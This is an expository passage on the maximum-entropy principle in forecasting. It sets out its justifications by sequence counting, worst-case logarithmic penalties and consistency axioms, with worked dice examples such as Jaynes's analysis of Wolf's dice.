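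Suppose the wait for a permit has a mean of 10 days and a standard deviation of 15. No maximum-entropy distribution exists under these constraints. The mean square must be 325, but an exponential distribution with the same mean has a mean square of only 200. Moving a probability of about one in 8,000 from the exponential distribution out to 1,000 days supplies the missing 125 and barely changes the mean or the entropy. Moving a smaller probability further out changes them even less, so there is always another distribution with slightly higher entropy. If a program limits the wait to 1,000 days, it will find a solution with a small lump of probability just below the limit. Such a lump at the edge of the range is a sign that the problem has no solution without the limit. A lognormal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives a sensible 6% chance of waiting more than 30 days,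 but it maximizes entropy under different constraints, which apply to the logarithm of the wait.

A forecaster who thinks inflation is more likely to surprise upwards may want to fix the mean, the variance and the skewness, a measure of asymmetry based on the average of x³. *On entropy, entropy-like quantities, and applications* (2022) notes that a maximum-entropy distribution with these constraints generally does not exist over the whole real line, although distributions can come arbitrarily close to the upper limit on the entropy. Any nonzero weight on x³ makes the density grow without limit in one direction, while a weight of zero gives the normal distribution, which has no skewness. The upper limit is therefore the normal distribution's entropy, and a tiny probability far out in one tail can supply the required skewness. The forecaster can avoid this difficulty by expressing the same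 opinion as percentiles with firm outer limits.

### Default priors for forecasters

In *What are some low-information priors that you find practically useful*, Linch (2020) asked users of an effective altruism forum which priors to start from when they know very little about a question. One contributor, Max Daniel, suggested maximum entropy as a general method, which gives the exponential distribution for a non-negative quantity with a known mean and the normal distribution for a quantity with a known mean and variance.

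Another contributor objected with the example of a bag of 100 balls, each either red or blue. Maximum entropy over the possible colourings makes them all equally probable, so after 99 red draws the probability that the last ball is red is still one half, which seems absurd. Aidan Goth replied that one should instead give equal weight to every possible proportion of red, which makes the probability 100/101. Goth thought that the first calculation assumes the balls are unrelated. The critic answered that this is a result of the calculation, not an assumption, and the critic is mathematically correct. Jaynes had presented the same feature as a virtue, since the principle introduces no correlations between trials unless the information contains some. For the bag it is a drawback, because most people who see 99 red balls believe that the balls have a common origin but have not written that belief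 down. Goth similarly concluded that the principle is rarely applicable in practice, because people usually know more than a mean or a variance and discard much of that knowledge when they apply the principle.

The same discussion gives a default for durations that conflicts with the exponential one. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reasoned that if an observer comes across something at no special moment, it has an even chance of lasting at least as long as it already has. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was 8 years old, and gave a 50% chance that it would stand for between 2.67 and 24 more years; it came down 20 years later.

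Under the exponential distribution, by contrast, the time already spent waiting does not affect the forecast of the remaining wait. Someone who has waited 30 days for the permit still has an even chance of getting it within another 6.9 days, whereas Gott's rule gives 30 days. The exponential forecast is reasonable if the 10-day average comes from thousands of similar applications. If the average was a guess, a 30-day wait is evidence that the guess was too low, and the exponential forecast does not use that evidence.

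## Justifying the choice by counting sequences, and testing for a missed constraint

One justification for preferring the maximum-entropy probabilities to others with the same mean comes from counting sequences. Ten throws of a die that average 4.5 might be five 4s and five 5s, which can occur in 252 different orders, or one 2, one 3, three 4s, two 5s and three 6s, which can occur in 50,400. The more varied second set therefore accounts for far more of the possible sequences with this average.

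### Why the count depends on entropy

If face 1 appears n₁ times in N throws, face 2 appears n₂ times and so on, the number of possible orders is

W = N! / (n₁! n₂! n₃! n₄! n₅! n₆!)

Stirling's approximation, log n! ≈ n log n − n, turns this into

log W ≈ N log N − (n₁ log n₁ + … + n₆ log n₆)

because the counts add up to N and the other terms cancel. Writing each count as N times a frequency f, we get

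log W ≈ −N (f₁ log f₁ + … + f₆ log f₆) = N × H(f)

The number of sequences therefore grows roughly as the exponential of N times the entropy of the frequencies. The approximation is poor for ten throws, but for 1,000 throws log W is within about 1% of N × H. The straight-line distribution with mean 4.5 has an entropy only 0.018 nats below the maximum, but over 1,000 throws, sequences with its frequencies are about 70 million times rarer than sequences with the maximum-entropy frequencies.

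The same arithmetic can justify a single forecast without repeated throws. Graham Wallis suggested this version in 1962, and Jaynes (1996) includes it in *Probability Theory* as the Wallis derivation. Suppose a forecaster divides the total probability of 1 into many equal portions and assigns each one at random to one of the six faces, with every face equally likely. If the resulting distribution does not have a mean of 4.5, the forecaster discards it and starts again. Among the distributions that meet this condition, the most probable is the one with the largest W. As the portions become smaller, it approaches the maximum-entropy distribution.

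*Explicit Bounds for Entropy Concentration under Linear Constraints* (Oikonomou and Grünwald, 2015) shows entropy concentration in a small example with no constraint. Five balls can go into three bins in 243 ways, which produce 21 sets of frequencies. The six most even sets account for 150 of the 243 ways. Gatterbauer's university lecture *Maximum Entropy* (2025) teaches the Wallis derivation through combinatorics and limits, without appealing to uncertainty.

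### How tightly the sequences cluster

*Concentration of Distributions at Entropy Maxima* (Jaynes, 1979) gives a rule for how far the entropy of the frequencies is likely to fall below the maximum. If ΔH is the size of this shortfall for a sequence of N throws, then for large N, 2NΔH follows a chi-squared distribution across all sequences that satisfy the constraints. A chi-squared distribution is the distribution of a sum of squares of independent standard normal variables, and its degrees of freedom are the number of squares in the sum. In this rule, the degrees of freedom equal the number of outcomes, minus one because the frequencies add up to 1, minus one for each constraint. The loaded die has six faces and one constraint, so there are four degrees of freedom.

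A chi-squared quantity with four degrees of freedom is below 9.49 in 95% of cases. For 1,000 throws, ΔH is then below 9.49/2,000, or 0.0047 nats. So 95% of the sequences that average 4.5 have frequencies whose entropy is between 1.609 and 1.614 nats. The table also gives the range for the share of sixes.

| Throws | Entropy in 95% of sequences | Share of sixes in 95% of sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.566 to 1.614 | 0.28 to 0.41 |
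| 1,000 | 1.609 to 1.614 | 0.327 to 0.368 |
| 10,000 | 1.6131 to 1.6136 | 0.341 to 0.354 |

The chi-squared distribution appears because, for frequencies that satisfy the constraints, the shortfall is exactly the relative entropy of the frequencies f from the maximum-entropy probabilities p. When f is close to p, this is about half the sum of (f − p)²/p over the faces. Multiplying by 2N gives

2NΔH ≈ sum over the faces of (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

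which is the statistic in the standard chi-squared test. Jaynes noticed the connection by accident. While checking an old computer program, he saw that NΔH was half of chi-squared in every case he had published.

The theorem assumes an exact average, but a reported 4.5 may be rounded. Entropy rises as the average moves towards 3.5, so for 1,000 throws there are tens of millions of times as many sequences averaging 4.45 as averaging 4.50. Most sequences whose average rounds to 4.5 therefore have an average close to 4.45, and their typical share of sixes is about 0.336 instead of 0.347. Oikonomou and Grünwald replace the large-N limit with explicit numbers of throws and allow such tolerances. They warn that the frequencies may no longer cluster if the tolerance on the constraint is too wide for the precision wanted in the frequencies.

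### From the whole record to one throw

Suppose someone throws a fair die N times and reports that the average was 4.5. By the conditional limit theorem, which Jan van Campenhout and Thomas Cover published in 1981, the probabilities for the first throw given that average approach the maximum-entropy probabilities as N grows.

This is because the maximum-entropy probabilities have an exponential form, so a sequence's probability depends only on the number of throws and the total number of spots. For a given number of throws, all sequences that average 4.5 are therefore equally probable with the maximum-entropy die, as they are with a fair one. Once we know the average, the two dice give the same probabilities for everything else in the record.

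In *Entropy Concentration and the Empirical Coding Game*, Grünwald (2008) uses this fact to prove stronger results. In 1,000 throws, the loaded die averages exactly 4.5 about once in 120 attempts. Any pattern that has probability ε for the loaded die therefore appears in at most a fraction 120ε of the sequences that average 4.5. The bound covers patterns of any kind, such as how often a 6 follows another 6, so nearly all of these sequences look like independent throws of the loaded die. Grünwald also shows that the first m throws, taken together, behave like independent throws of the loaded die if m becomes a negligible fraction of N as N grows. Some such limit is needed, because the first 999 throws and the average determine the last one.

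These results also hold when the original die is not fair, with relative entropy from its probabilities in place of entropy. The forecaster therefore cannot use counting to choose the reference distribution.

### Whether sequences deserve equal weight

Seidenfeld objects that giving every sequence the same weight is right only for independent throws of a fair die. A fair die would average 4.5 or more over 1,000 throws less than once in 10⁷⁷ attempts, so the reported average is overwhelming evidence against the equal weighting that the calculation assumes.

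The assumption also rules out learning from past results, as it did for the bag of red and blue balls. A contributor to *The Zen of Maxent as a Generalization of Bayes Updates*, an online discussion, makes the same point about repeated trials. A forecaster who takes the assumption literally will still give each face a probability of one-sixth on throw 1,001, even after learning that the first 1,000 throws averaged 4.5. The conditional limit theorem applies to throws inside the reported record, and Seidenfeld is right that extending it to the next throw, as Jaynes's problem requires, takes a further argument.

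A forecaster who expects the next throw to resemble the recorded ones, because the die stays the same, is assuming that throws carry information about one another, and so cannot also hold that all sequences are equally probable. If the forecaster instead considers every set of six face probabilities equally likely, then every set of counts is equally probable, however many orders it can occur in. Five 4s and five 5s are then as likely as the more varied record of ten throws.

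| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sequences equally probable | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |
| All sets of counts equally probable | 0.062 | 0.078 | 0.103 | 0.153 | 0.261 | 0.342 |

The table gives the expected frequencies in a very long record that averages 4.5. The two rows are close, so a forecaster who bets on a single throw loses little by using either. In the second row, however, the records no longer cluster around the expected frequencies, and 0.342 is an average over records in which the share of sixes runs from 0 to 0.7. Other priors can change the forecast more. In *Dice, entropy, and likelihood*, Frieden (1985) found that Bayesian estimates for Jaynes's die "depart radically" from the maximum-entropy solution.

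Shalizi, in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)*, accepts the mathematics but interprets it more narrowly. He starts from Sanov's theorem, which says that the probability that N independent draws from a distribution p will have frequencies close to q is roughly e^(−N·D(q‖p)), where D is relative entropy. Suppose we draw many large samples from a uniform distribution and discard those without the required average. Almost all the remaining samples will have frequencies near the maximum-entropy distribution, because it has the smallest relative entropy from uniform among those allowed. For Shalizi, the method is a shortcut for this exact probability calculation, and it works only when the sampling has this form. It also ignores the fluctuations that the exact calculation includes.

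The Wallis derivation answers part of this objection. It needs no fair die and no long run, because it scatters portions of probability rather than throws, and it gives a distribution for a single throw. But it still assumes that each portion lands independently. If a forecaster instead drew the six probabilities from a uniform distribution over all possible divisions, there would be no peak at the maximum-entropy distribution. *Combinatorial Information Theory*, which defends the counting approach, treats counting as more fundamental than the entropy formula and derives different entropy functions for systems that need a different count. On that view, Shannon's formula is correct where the multinomial count W is correct, so the forecaster has to justify using W.

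Oikonomou and Grünwald avoid probabilities altogether. They count the ways to build an object out of identical units, such as an image from pixels, and show that most of the ways lead to something close to maximum entropy. This doesn't require a fair die, but going from "most" to "probably" again requires giving each way equal weight. They claim only that maximum entropy is certainly justified in some cases and that concentration plays a large part in the justification. Foley and Scharfenaker instead build a preference for high entropy into a Bayesian prior.

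Jaynes limited the claim to cases where the analysis includes "all the constraints actually operating in the random experiment". In Grünwald's example, the loaded die turns out to show only 4 and 5, half the time each, which rules out the vast majority of sequences that average 4.5. The theorem then applies to the remaining sequences and gives a different answer. This suggests a test for missed constraints that doesn't require a forecaster to believe in equal weights. If the observed frequencies have much less entropy than the known constraints allow, something else is probably affecting the results.

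### Rudolf Wolf's dice

In the mid-nineteenth century, Wolf threw a pair of dice 20,000 times and recorded every result. Jaynes (1978) analysed the white die in *Where Do We Stand on Maximum Entropy?*. For a fair die, each face should appear about 3,333 times, with a standard deviation of about 53.

| Face | Wolf's count | Fair die | Average constrained | Both constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,246 | 3,333 | 3,059 | 3,287 |
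| 2 | 3,449 | 3,333 | 3,164 | 3,393 |
| 3 | 2,897 | 3,333 | 3,272 | 2,823 |
| 4 | 2,841 | 3,333 | 3,384 | 2,915 |
| 5 | 3,635 | 3,333 | 3,500 | 3,731 |
| 6 | 3,932 | 3,333 | 3,620 | 3,852 |

The frequencies have an entropy of 1.78499 nats, which is 0.00677 less than the 1.79176 of a fair die. Forecasting with fair-die probabilities would worsen the logarithmic score by only 0.01 bits per throw. With no constraints there are five degrees of freedom, so a fair die would give a value of 2NΔH above 11.1 only 5% of the time. The observed value is 271, so Wolf's die was not fair.

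Jaynes then asked which physical defects a real die was likely to have. One comes from the hollowed-out spots, which leave the 6 side lightest and move the centre of gravity towards the 1, so the 6 comes up more often. He represented this defect by constraining the average number of spots per throw, which was 3.5983 in Wolf's record.

The other likely defect is in the shape. Someone cutting a cube can easily make two dimensions equal, but matching the third is harder. If the die is slightly too long between one pair of opposite faces, it will rest on those faces less often, because its centre of gravity is higher when it does. On Wolf's die, 3 and 4 are opposite each other and together came up 28.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% expected for a fair die. Jaynes represented this defect with a quantity equal to 1 for faces 1, 2, 5 and 6 and −2 for faces 3 and 4. Its average is zero for a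 fair die and was 0.1393 in Wolf's rolls.

| Constraints | Maximum entropy | Shortfall | 2NΔH | Degrees of freedom | Exceeded by chance 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.79176 | 0.00677 | 270.8 | 5 | 11.1 |
| Average number of spots | 1.79010 | 0.00511 | 204.5 | 4 | 9.5 |
| Share of 3s and 4s | 1.78678 | 0.00179 | 71.7 | 4 | 9.5 |
| Both | 1.78522 | 0.00023 | 9.4 | 3 | 7.8 |

The two constraints together account for nearly all the shortfall. Without measuring the die, Jaynes inferred that it was too long in the 3–4 direction and that its centre of gravity lay away from the 6.

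The average alone would have been a poor guide. It is accurate, and adding it reduces the overall shortfall, but it lowers the expected number of 1s to 3,059, which is further from Wolf's 3,246 than the fair die's 3,333. The exponential form spreads the effect of a high average smoothly over all six faces, although much of the real irregularity was in the 3 and the 4. A forecaster who knows only that Jaynes's own die averages 4.5 runs the same risk.

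Two constraints may not be enough. With three degrees of freedom, a value of 9.4 or more occurs by chance about 2.5% of the time, which hints at a third, smaller defect. In 1978 Jaynes argued for five degrees of freedom, which would raise the figure to about 10%, but a year later he admitted that the argument was "hastily concocted" and had bothered him. Three seems right, because the two averages used as constraints come from the same data being tested. Even three may be too many if the analyst picks the 3–4 direction after seeing which faces are rare.

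A Bayesian comparison does not depend on a 5% threshold. *Wolf's Dice*, an online analysis, compares a fair die with a die whose face probabilities are unknown, treating every possible set of probabilities as equally likely. Wolf's counts are about 10⁵⁰ times as probable under the second hypothesis. The same method can test Jaynes's two defects, using a model in which 3 and 4 are equally probable, 2 and 5 are equally probable, and 1 and 6 may differ but have the same combined probability as 2 and 5. Wolf's counts are about 6,000 times as probable under this model as under the one with unrestricted probabilities, which gives weight to many dice unlike Wolf's. The comparison therefore favours the two defects over an unexplained bias.

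Shalizi credits Jaynes with seeing that models need testing, but thinks the test is inconsistent with Jaynes's Bayesian views and does not justify maximum entropy as a general method. The test can reject a set of constraints, but it cannot show which one to add. Jaynes found the second constraint by thinking about how people make dice.

### Using the test

The test requires the frequency of every outcome, so a forecaster who knows only a die's average cannot apply it. A forecaster who has the counts can compute the maximum-entropy distribution for the current constraints, multiply the entropy shortfall by 2N and compare the result with the chi-squared value. If the shortfall is too large, the outcomes with the biggest gaps between observed and expected counts may suggest a missed constraint, which the forecaster should then check on different data.

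Passing the test means little when N is small. If 200 throws had shown the same frequencies as Wolf's 20,000, 2NΔH would have been 2.7, and the fair die would have passed easily. With millions of observations, the test rejects constraints whose errors are too small to affect any decision. The shortfall ΔH is then the better guide, because it is the average logarithmic penalty per observation, on the recorded data, from omitting a constraint.

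## Justifying the choice by the worst-case forecasting penalty

The counting argument assumes that all sequences of throws are equally probable. In 1979 the mathematician Flemming Topsøe defended maximum entropy without this assumption. He compared forecasts by the worst average penalty each could incur. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, extended his result from the logarithmic score to other penalties, but took no position on whether anyone should use maximum entropy.

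### Forecasting as a game

In this game, the forecaster names a distribution over the six faces, and a second player, whom game theorists call nature, picks the die's true probabilities, which can be anything with a mean of 4.5. The forecaster's penalty is the average logarithmic score. Imagining nature as an opponent is a way to find the worst case and doesn't assume that nature is hostile.

The table shows the average penalty, in nats, for three forecasts. The rival forecast gives the faces probabilities of 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.35, so its mean is also 4.5.

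| Forecast | Truth: half on 4, half on 5 | Truth: half on 3, half on 6 | Truth: 0.3 on 1, 0.7 on 6 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 1.614 | 1.614 | 1.614 | 1.614 |
| Rival | 1.498 | 2.023 | 1.426 | 2.023 |
| Fair die | 1.792 | 1.792 | 1.792 | 1.792 |

The rival forecast does better in two of the three cases, but only the maximum-entropy forecast guarantees an average penalty of 1.614 nats.

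The first of the proof's two steps, as in Strimmer's short proof, is to show that the average penalty of the maximum-entropy forecast depends on the true distribution only through its mean. For this die, the penalty for face x is 3.283 − 0.371x, which averages 1.614 whenever the mean is 4.5.

If the forecaster chooses any other distribution q, its expected penalty when the maximum-entropy distribution p is true is H(p) + D(p‖q), which is more than 1.614. The rival, for example, has an expected penalty of 1.667 in that case. Every forecast other than p therefore has a larger worst-case penalty. The same two steps work for any constraints on expected values, as long as a distribution of the exponential form satisfies them. The forecaster was free to choose a distribution with a different mean, but the forecast with the smallest worst-case penalty satisfies the constraint anyway.

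The penalty is the same whichever player moves first. If nature had to reveal the die before the forecast, the forecaster would copy its probabilities and incur an expected penalty equal to its entropy. Nature would therefore choose the die with the highest entropy, and the penalty would again be 1.614. Grünwald and Dawid show that this equality, a minimax theorem, holds very generally when the set of possible truths is closed and convex. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of any two of its distributions.

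A coin that lands heads with probability either 0.1 or 0.9 shows why the set of candidate distributions should be convex. The two distributions have the same entropy, so maximising entropy over just these two gives a tie. A forecaster who chose 0.9 would incur an average penalty of 3.0 bits if the truth were 0.1. The safest forecast is 50:50, which has a penalty of 1 bit in either case, but maximising entropy gives this forecast only if the candidates include mixtures of the two distributions.

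### What the guarantee is worth to a bettor

Grünwald and Dawid name data compression and Kelly gambling as problems where the logarithmic score is clearly the right penalty. A Kelly gambler divides all their money among the possible outcomes on every round. Suppose a bookmaker pays six times the stake on the winning face of a die, which would be fair odds if the die were fair. A gambler who bets a fraction q(x) of their money on each face x multiplies it by 6q(x) when x comes up, so the average logarithmic growth per throw is log 6 minus the average logarithmic score.

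With the maximum-entropy division, the gambler's long-run growth rate is 1.792 − 1.614 = 0.178 nats per throw, or about 19.5%, on any die that averages 4.5. With the rival division, the gambler would lose about 21% per throw on one such die, which shows only 3 and 6.

The bookmaker's odds also give the reference distribution a concrete meaning. If the odds come from some other distribution, the safest division that satisfies the constraint is the one with the smallest relative entropy from the bookmaker's probabilities.

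### Other penalties have other safest forecasts

The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the forecast and the result, where the result counts as 1 for the face that came up and 0 for the others. When face x comes up, the forecast q pays

1 + (q₁² + q₂² + … + q₆²) − 2q(x)

Under the Brier score, the average penalty for a forecast of a die roll depends only on the mean roll if the penalty changes by the same amount from each face to the next. The forecast probabilities must therefore lie on a straight line. With a mean of 4.5, they rise from 0.024 for a 1 to 0.310 for a 6.

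| Forecast | Worst average logarithmic score (nats) | Worst average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 1.614 | 0.823 |
| Straight line | 1.942 | 0.776 |
| Fair die | 1.792 | 0.833 |
| Half on 4, half on 5 | infinite | 1.500 |

Each of the first two forecasts is the safest under only one of the two scores, and they treat rare outcomes differently. When the reported average is above 4.67, the straight line would give face 1 a negative probability, so the safest Brier forecast gives it zero. For an average of 5, faces 1 and 2 both get zero, and faces 3 to 6 get 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gave a possible face zero probability would risk an infinite penalty.

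Suppose instead that the forecaster must name one face and receives a penalty of 1 if it is wrong. A forecaster who uses the maximum-entropy probabilities will always name 6, and will always be wrong if the die shows only 4 and 5. A safer policy is to pick at random, naming 4 with probability 1/6, 5 with probability 1/3 and 6 with probability 1/2. This is right at least a quarter of the time on any die that averages 4.5, and no policy guarantees more.

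Every penalty has its own measure of uncertainty, called its entropy. For squared error it is the variance, and for the logarithmic score it is Shannon's entropy. Grünwald and Dawid, who use the term in this general sense, show that under broad conditions maximising a penalty's entropy leads to the safest action under that penalty. When the forecaster has to name one face, maximising the entropy assigns a probability of one quarter each to 3, 4, 5 and 6. All four guesses are equally good under that distribution, so the forecaster still has to work out the safe way of mixing them. The game therefore justifies maximising Shannon's entropy only for someone who has a reason to use the logarithmic score.

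### The logarithmic score as a default

Landes and Williamson (2013), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, offer such a reason for people who don't yet know what decisions their beliefs will affect. They propose four conditions on the loss that someone should expect from a belief about a proposition that turns out to be true:

- Full belief in it costs nothing.
- The loss rises as the degree of belief falls.
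- The loss depends only on the belief in that proposition, not on beliefs about others.
- Losses on unrelated matters add up.

By the third condition, the loss is a function f of the degree of belief. If someone believes two unrelated propositions to degrees x and y, they believe both to degree xy, so the fourth condition requires f(xy) = f(x) + f(y). The only functions that also meet the first two conditions are positive multiples of −log x.

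The Brier score fails two of the conditions. If a forecast gives a six a probability of 0.35 and a six comes up, the penalty can be 0.54 or 0.845, depending on how the forecaster spread the remaining 0.65 over the other faces. A 50:50 forecast for one coin has a penalty of 0.5, but a forecast of equal probabilities for the four outcomes of two coins has a penalty of 0.75 rather than 1, the sum of the penalties for each coin.

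The fourth condition seems the hardest to defend as a description of real losses. A farmer who wrongly dismisses forecasts of both frost and drought may lose one crop, not two. Landes and Williamson claim only that the four conditions are plausible presumptions for someone who doesn't know the true losses. They say that someone who does know them should arguably minimise the worst case for those losses instead. So this argument gives a forecaster who will be judged by the Brier score no reason to report the maximum-entropy forecast.

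### Objective Bayesianism

The loss argument is part of a wider theory of rational belief called objective Bayesianism. In Williamson's version, degrees of belief must meet three norms. Under the structural norm, they should obey the laws of probability, so the belief that the next card is black should equal the belief that it is a spade plus the belief that it is a club. Under the evidential norm, they should fit the evidence, so someone who knows that the deck is complete should believe to degree 0.25 that the next card is a club. Under the equivocation norm, they should otherwise be as even as possible. If an experiment has four possible outcomes and we know only that the first has probability 0.1, the other three should get 0.3 each.

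Maximum entropy puts the third norm into practice. Given these norms, Williamson does not need Bayes's rule as a separate requirement for revising beliefs.

Philosophers usually defend each norm with a different argument. Someone whose beliefs break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money however things turn out, and someone whose beliefs don't match known chances will lose money in the long run. Usually only the third norm is justified by worst-case loss, but Landes and Williamson derive all three from it. They allow beliefs that don't add up to 1 or don't fit the evidence, and prove that the beliefs with the smallest worst-case logarithmic loss are probabilities that fit the evidence and maximise a form of entropy.

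The proof depends on a step, presented as a convention, that rescales beliefs so that the total over any set of mutually exclusive and exhaustive propositions is at most 1. Without this step, a person could believe every proposition fully and never lose anything. A sceptic could fairly reply that the rescaling already contains part of the first norm.

The "form of entropy" depends on which beliefs are scored and how much weight each kind gets. Landes and Williamson score beliefs about all propositions, such as "the next throw is even", as well as beliefs about single outcomes. For a four-sided die that averages 1.7, the safest belief in a 1 is 0.533 if every way of dividing up the outcomes gets equal weight. Ordinary maximum entropy gives 0.549, the limit as the weight on everything except single outcomes shrinks to zero.

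They prefer the ordinary version because irrelevant additions to the language do not affect it. Adding an unrelated yes-or-no proposition lowers the equal-weight answer to 0.530 but leaves the ordinary one at 0.549. This argument covers additions that split every outcome into the same number of cases. Seidenfeld's fourteen cases split the faces of a die unequally, so preferring ordinary entropy does not solve that problem. Williamson proposes using the basic possibilities of one's own language, because languages evolve to describe the world efficiently and so carry some evidence about it. That favours the six faces over the fourteen cases, but it helps less with quantities such as inflation, which people can describe equally well in several ways.

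Sometimes there is no most even belief. If someone knows only that a coin favours tails, their probability of tails must be above one half, but it could always be closer to one half. Objective Bayesians therefore require beliefs to be sufficiently even, and let practical needs determine what is sufficient.

Williamson assumes that the world contains empirical probabilities and that the evidence limits what they can be, whereas Jaynes rejected that idea. The difference matters for the game because nature has to choose a true distribution. If probabilities describe only a person's information, it isn't clear what nature would be choosing.

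### Why guard against the worst case?

Grünwald and Dawid warn that minimax rules have problems of their own. The obvious one is that the true distribution isn't chosen to maximise the forecaster's penalty. A forecaster who thinks some dice are more common than others could minimise the expected penalty instead of the worst-case penalty.

For the loaded die, choosing maximum entropy for its worst-case guarantee gives up little expected accuracy. Someone who considers all sets of six face probabilities that give a mean throw of 4.5 equally likely would make a forecast close to the maximum-entropy one. They would expect their forecast to reduce the penalty by less than 0.003 nats per throw, but its worst-case penalty is about 0.06 nats higher. Maximum entropy would give up more if the forecaster had good reason to expect a particular kind of die, although an objective Bayesian would say that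 such a reason is evidence and belongs in the constraints.

The guarantee also covers only the average penalty. On a single throw, the maximum-entropy forecast incurs a penalty of 2.91 nats if a one comes up. A forecaster who wanted to minimize the largest possible penalty on any throw would give each face equal probability, which makes the penalty 1.792 nats whatever comes up. This is also a worst-case criterion, but it ignores the reported average.

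Meeting the worst-case guarantee also doesn't show that a forecast is close to the truth. The forecast based only on the average number of spots meets the guarantee on Wolf's record, but it doesn't predict the shortage of 3s and 4s.

How much to fear error is partly a matter of temperament. Babic quotes Thomas Jefferson's view that "ignorance is preferable to error" and William James, who thought such nervousness about error excessive. Even someone as cautious as Jefferson has to decide how heavily to penalize each kind of error before choosing the safest belief. Under one of Babic's penalties, which treats false positives and false negatives differently, a person is equally exposed to both when they assign a probability of 0.42, not 0.5.

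### Whether avoiding loss is a reason for belief

Critics could object that an argument from losses shows at most that a belief would be useful, and is no more evidence for the belief than a bribe to believe that the die will show a six is evidence that it will. One reply is to interpret the penalty as a measure of inaccuracy. The mathematics stays the same, but the forecaster is then minimising worst-case inaccuracy, which seems a proper aim for belief.

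Williamson (2018), in *Justifying the Principle of Indifference*, rejects this reply. According to evidentialism, a belief is rational if and only if it is compatible with the evidence. Both the straight-line distribution and the maximum-entropy distribution are compatible with an average of 4.5, so an evidentialist has to allow both, whereas the inaccuracy argument implies that only one is rational. Williamson finds evidentialism more plausible and defends the norms by their practical consequences instead. The drawback, as Landes and Williamson had noted, is that on the practical reading the conclusion holds only until the true losses are known.

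The practical reading seems good enough for a forecaster, because publishing a forecast is an action, and it is normal to judge actions by the losses they could cause. The difficulty is greater for someone who wants to know what to believe. Landes and Williamson suggest separating belief from decision. A person can believe only that the die's probabilities give a mean of 4.5, without favouring any of the distributions that fit, and then use the maximum-entropy distribution when they have to act.

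### When the truth violates the constraints

The guarantee fails if the die's true mean is not 4.5. Because the penalty for each face is 3.283 − 0.371x, the average penalty is 3.283 − 0.371 × (true mean). If the true mean is 5, the average penalty is 1.43 nats, less than guaranteed. It rises to 1.80 if the true mean is 4, and to 1.98 if the die is fair. A forecaster who ignored the reported mean and gave each face equal probability would have a penalty of 1.792 in every case, so using the reported mean lowers the average penalty only if the true mean is above about 4.02.

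The worst-case penalty explains why a forecaster who allows a margin of error around the observed average chooses the mean within it closest to the fair die's 3.5. If 100 throws average 4.5, a margin of two standard errors runs from 4.16 to 4.84, and the expected penalty is largest for a die with a mean of 4.16. The maximum-entropy forecast with that mean has an expected penalty of at most 1.716 nats for any die within the margin, while the forecast with mean 4.5 can have one of 1.740. A forecaster who doubts the reported average should widen the margin, which extends the guarantee to more dice but raises the maximum penalty.

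Sakthivadivel (2025), in *The Relation of Bias with Risk in Empirically Constrained Inferences*, approaches the same question through classifiers, which are rules that assign labels to observations. Suppose an analyst knows only a classifier's average error and wants to infer the distribution of the true labels. Sakthivadivel shows that, with unlimited samples, maximum entropy is the best choice if relative entropy measures the error in the inferred distribution. The paper also argues that no other measure makes it best, but the proof considers only measures that are averages of some function of the predicted probabilities. Squared relative entropy is not such an average, and it is smallest at the same distribution. The result relies on the large-sample clustering behind the counting argument, so it needs the same assumption about how the samples arise.

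Sakthivadivel's second result is that an unsupported assumption can lower the expected error without improving the classifier. For a convex loss and outcomes without heavy tails, the expected error is roughly proportional to 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the observations and the labels. An analyst who assumes a correlation of 0.5 that the data don't support will therefore expect about a quarter less error than one who assumes no correlation, before a small correction. A low expected penalty can thus be a sign of an invented constraint. Sakthivadivel adds that leaving out unsupported assumptions does not guarantee a good inference when the available information is inadequate.

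## Justifying the choice by consistency axioms, and the rival entropies

The worst-case argument persuades only people who accept the logarithmic score. In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson defended maximum entropy by listing requirements that any rule for turning constraints into probabilities should meet, and they argued that only maximum entropy meets them all. Their argument uses neither penalties nor sequences of throws.

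### Requirements on a rule of inference

Jizba and Korbel (2019), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, state the requirements for a finite list of outcomes:

- The rule gives exactly one answer.
- Relabelling the outcomes relabels the probabilities and changes nothing else.
- If some information concerns only a subset of the outcomes, the forecaster can treat the subset alone or as part of the whole list and get the same answer.
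- If two systems are independent, the forecaster can treat them separately or together and get the same answer.
- Without any constraint, all outcomes are equally probable.

For a continuous quantity, the second requirement means that the forecast must not depend on the choice of coordinates. It must be the same whether we describe a box by its side length or by its volume.

A die illustrates the requirement about subsets. Suppose someone reports that the even throws average 4.5. A forecaster who considers only the faces 2, 4 and 6 gives them maximum-entropy probabilities of 0.216, 0.318 and 0.466. A forecaster who considers all six faces must reach those same three probabilities for a throw known to be even. The report also gives no reason to prefer one odd face to another.

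Shore and Johnson originally left the last requirement implicit. In *Comments on and correction to "Axiomatic derivation..."*, Johnson and Shore (1983) admitted that their original axioms did not yield the result for a finite list of outcomes. They added the requirement that a forecast should not change if it already agrees with the new information.

### How the axioms lead to entropy

The requirements on uniqueness, labels and subsets imply that the rule maximises a sum with one term for each outcome, g(p₁) + g(p₂) + …, where g is a function not yet determined. Roughly, the relative probabilities of two outcomes in a subset cannot depend on anything outside the subset, so no term can involve the probabilities of more than one outcome.

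The requirement about independent systems then determines g. Take a red die and a blue die, with a constraint on the average of each. At the maximum, the slope of g at the probability of red face i and blue face j must satisfy

g′(pᵢⱼ) = α + βi + γj

where α, β and γ are constants. Shore and Johnson required the joint probability to be the product of a probability for the red face and one for the blue face. The slope of g must therefore turn a product into a sum, and the logarithm is the only smooth function that does so. This makes g(p) equal to −p log p, apart from terms that don't affect the maximum.

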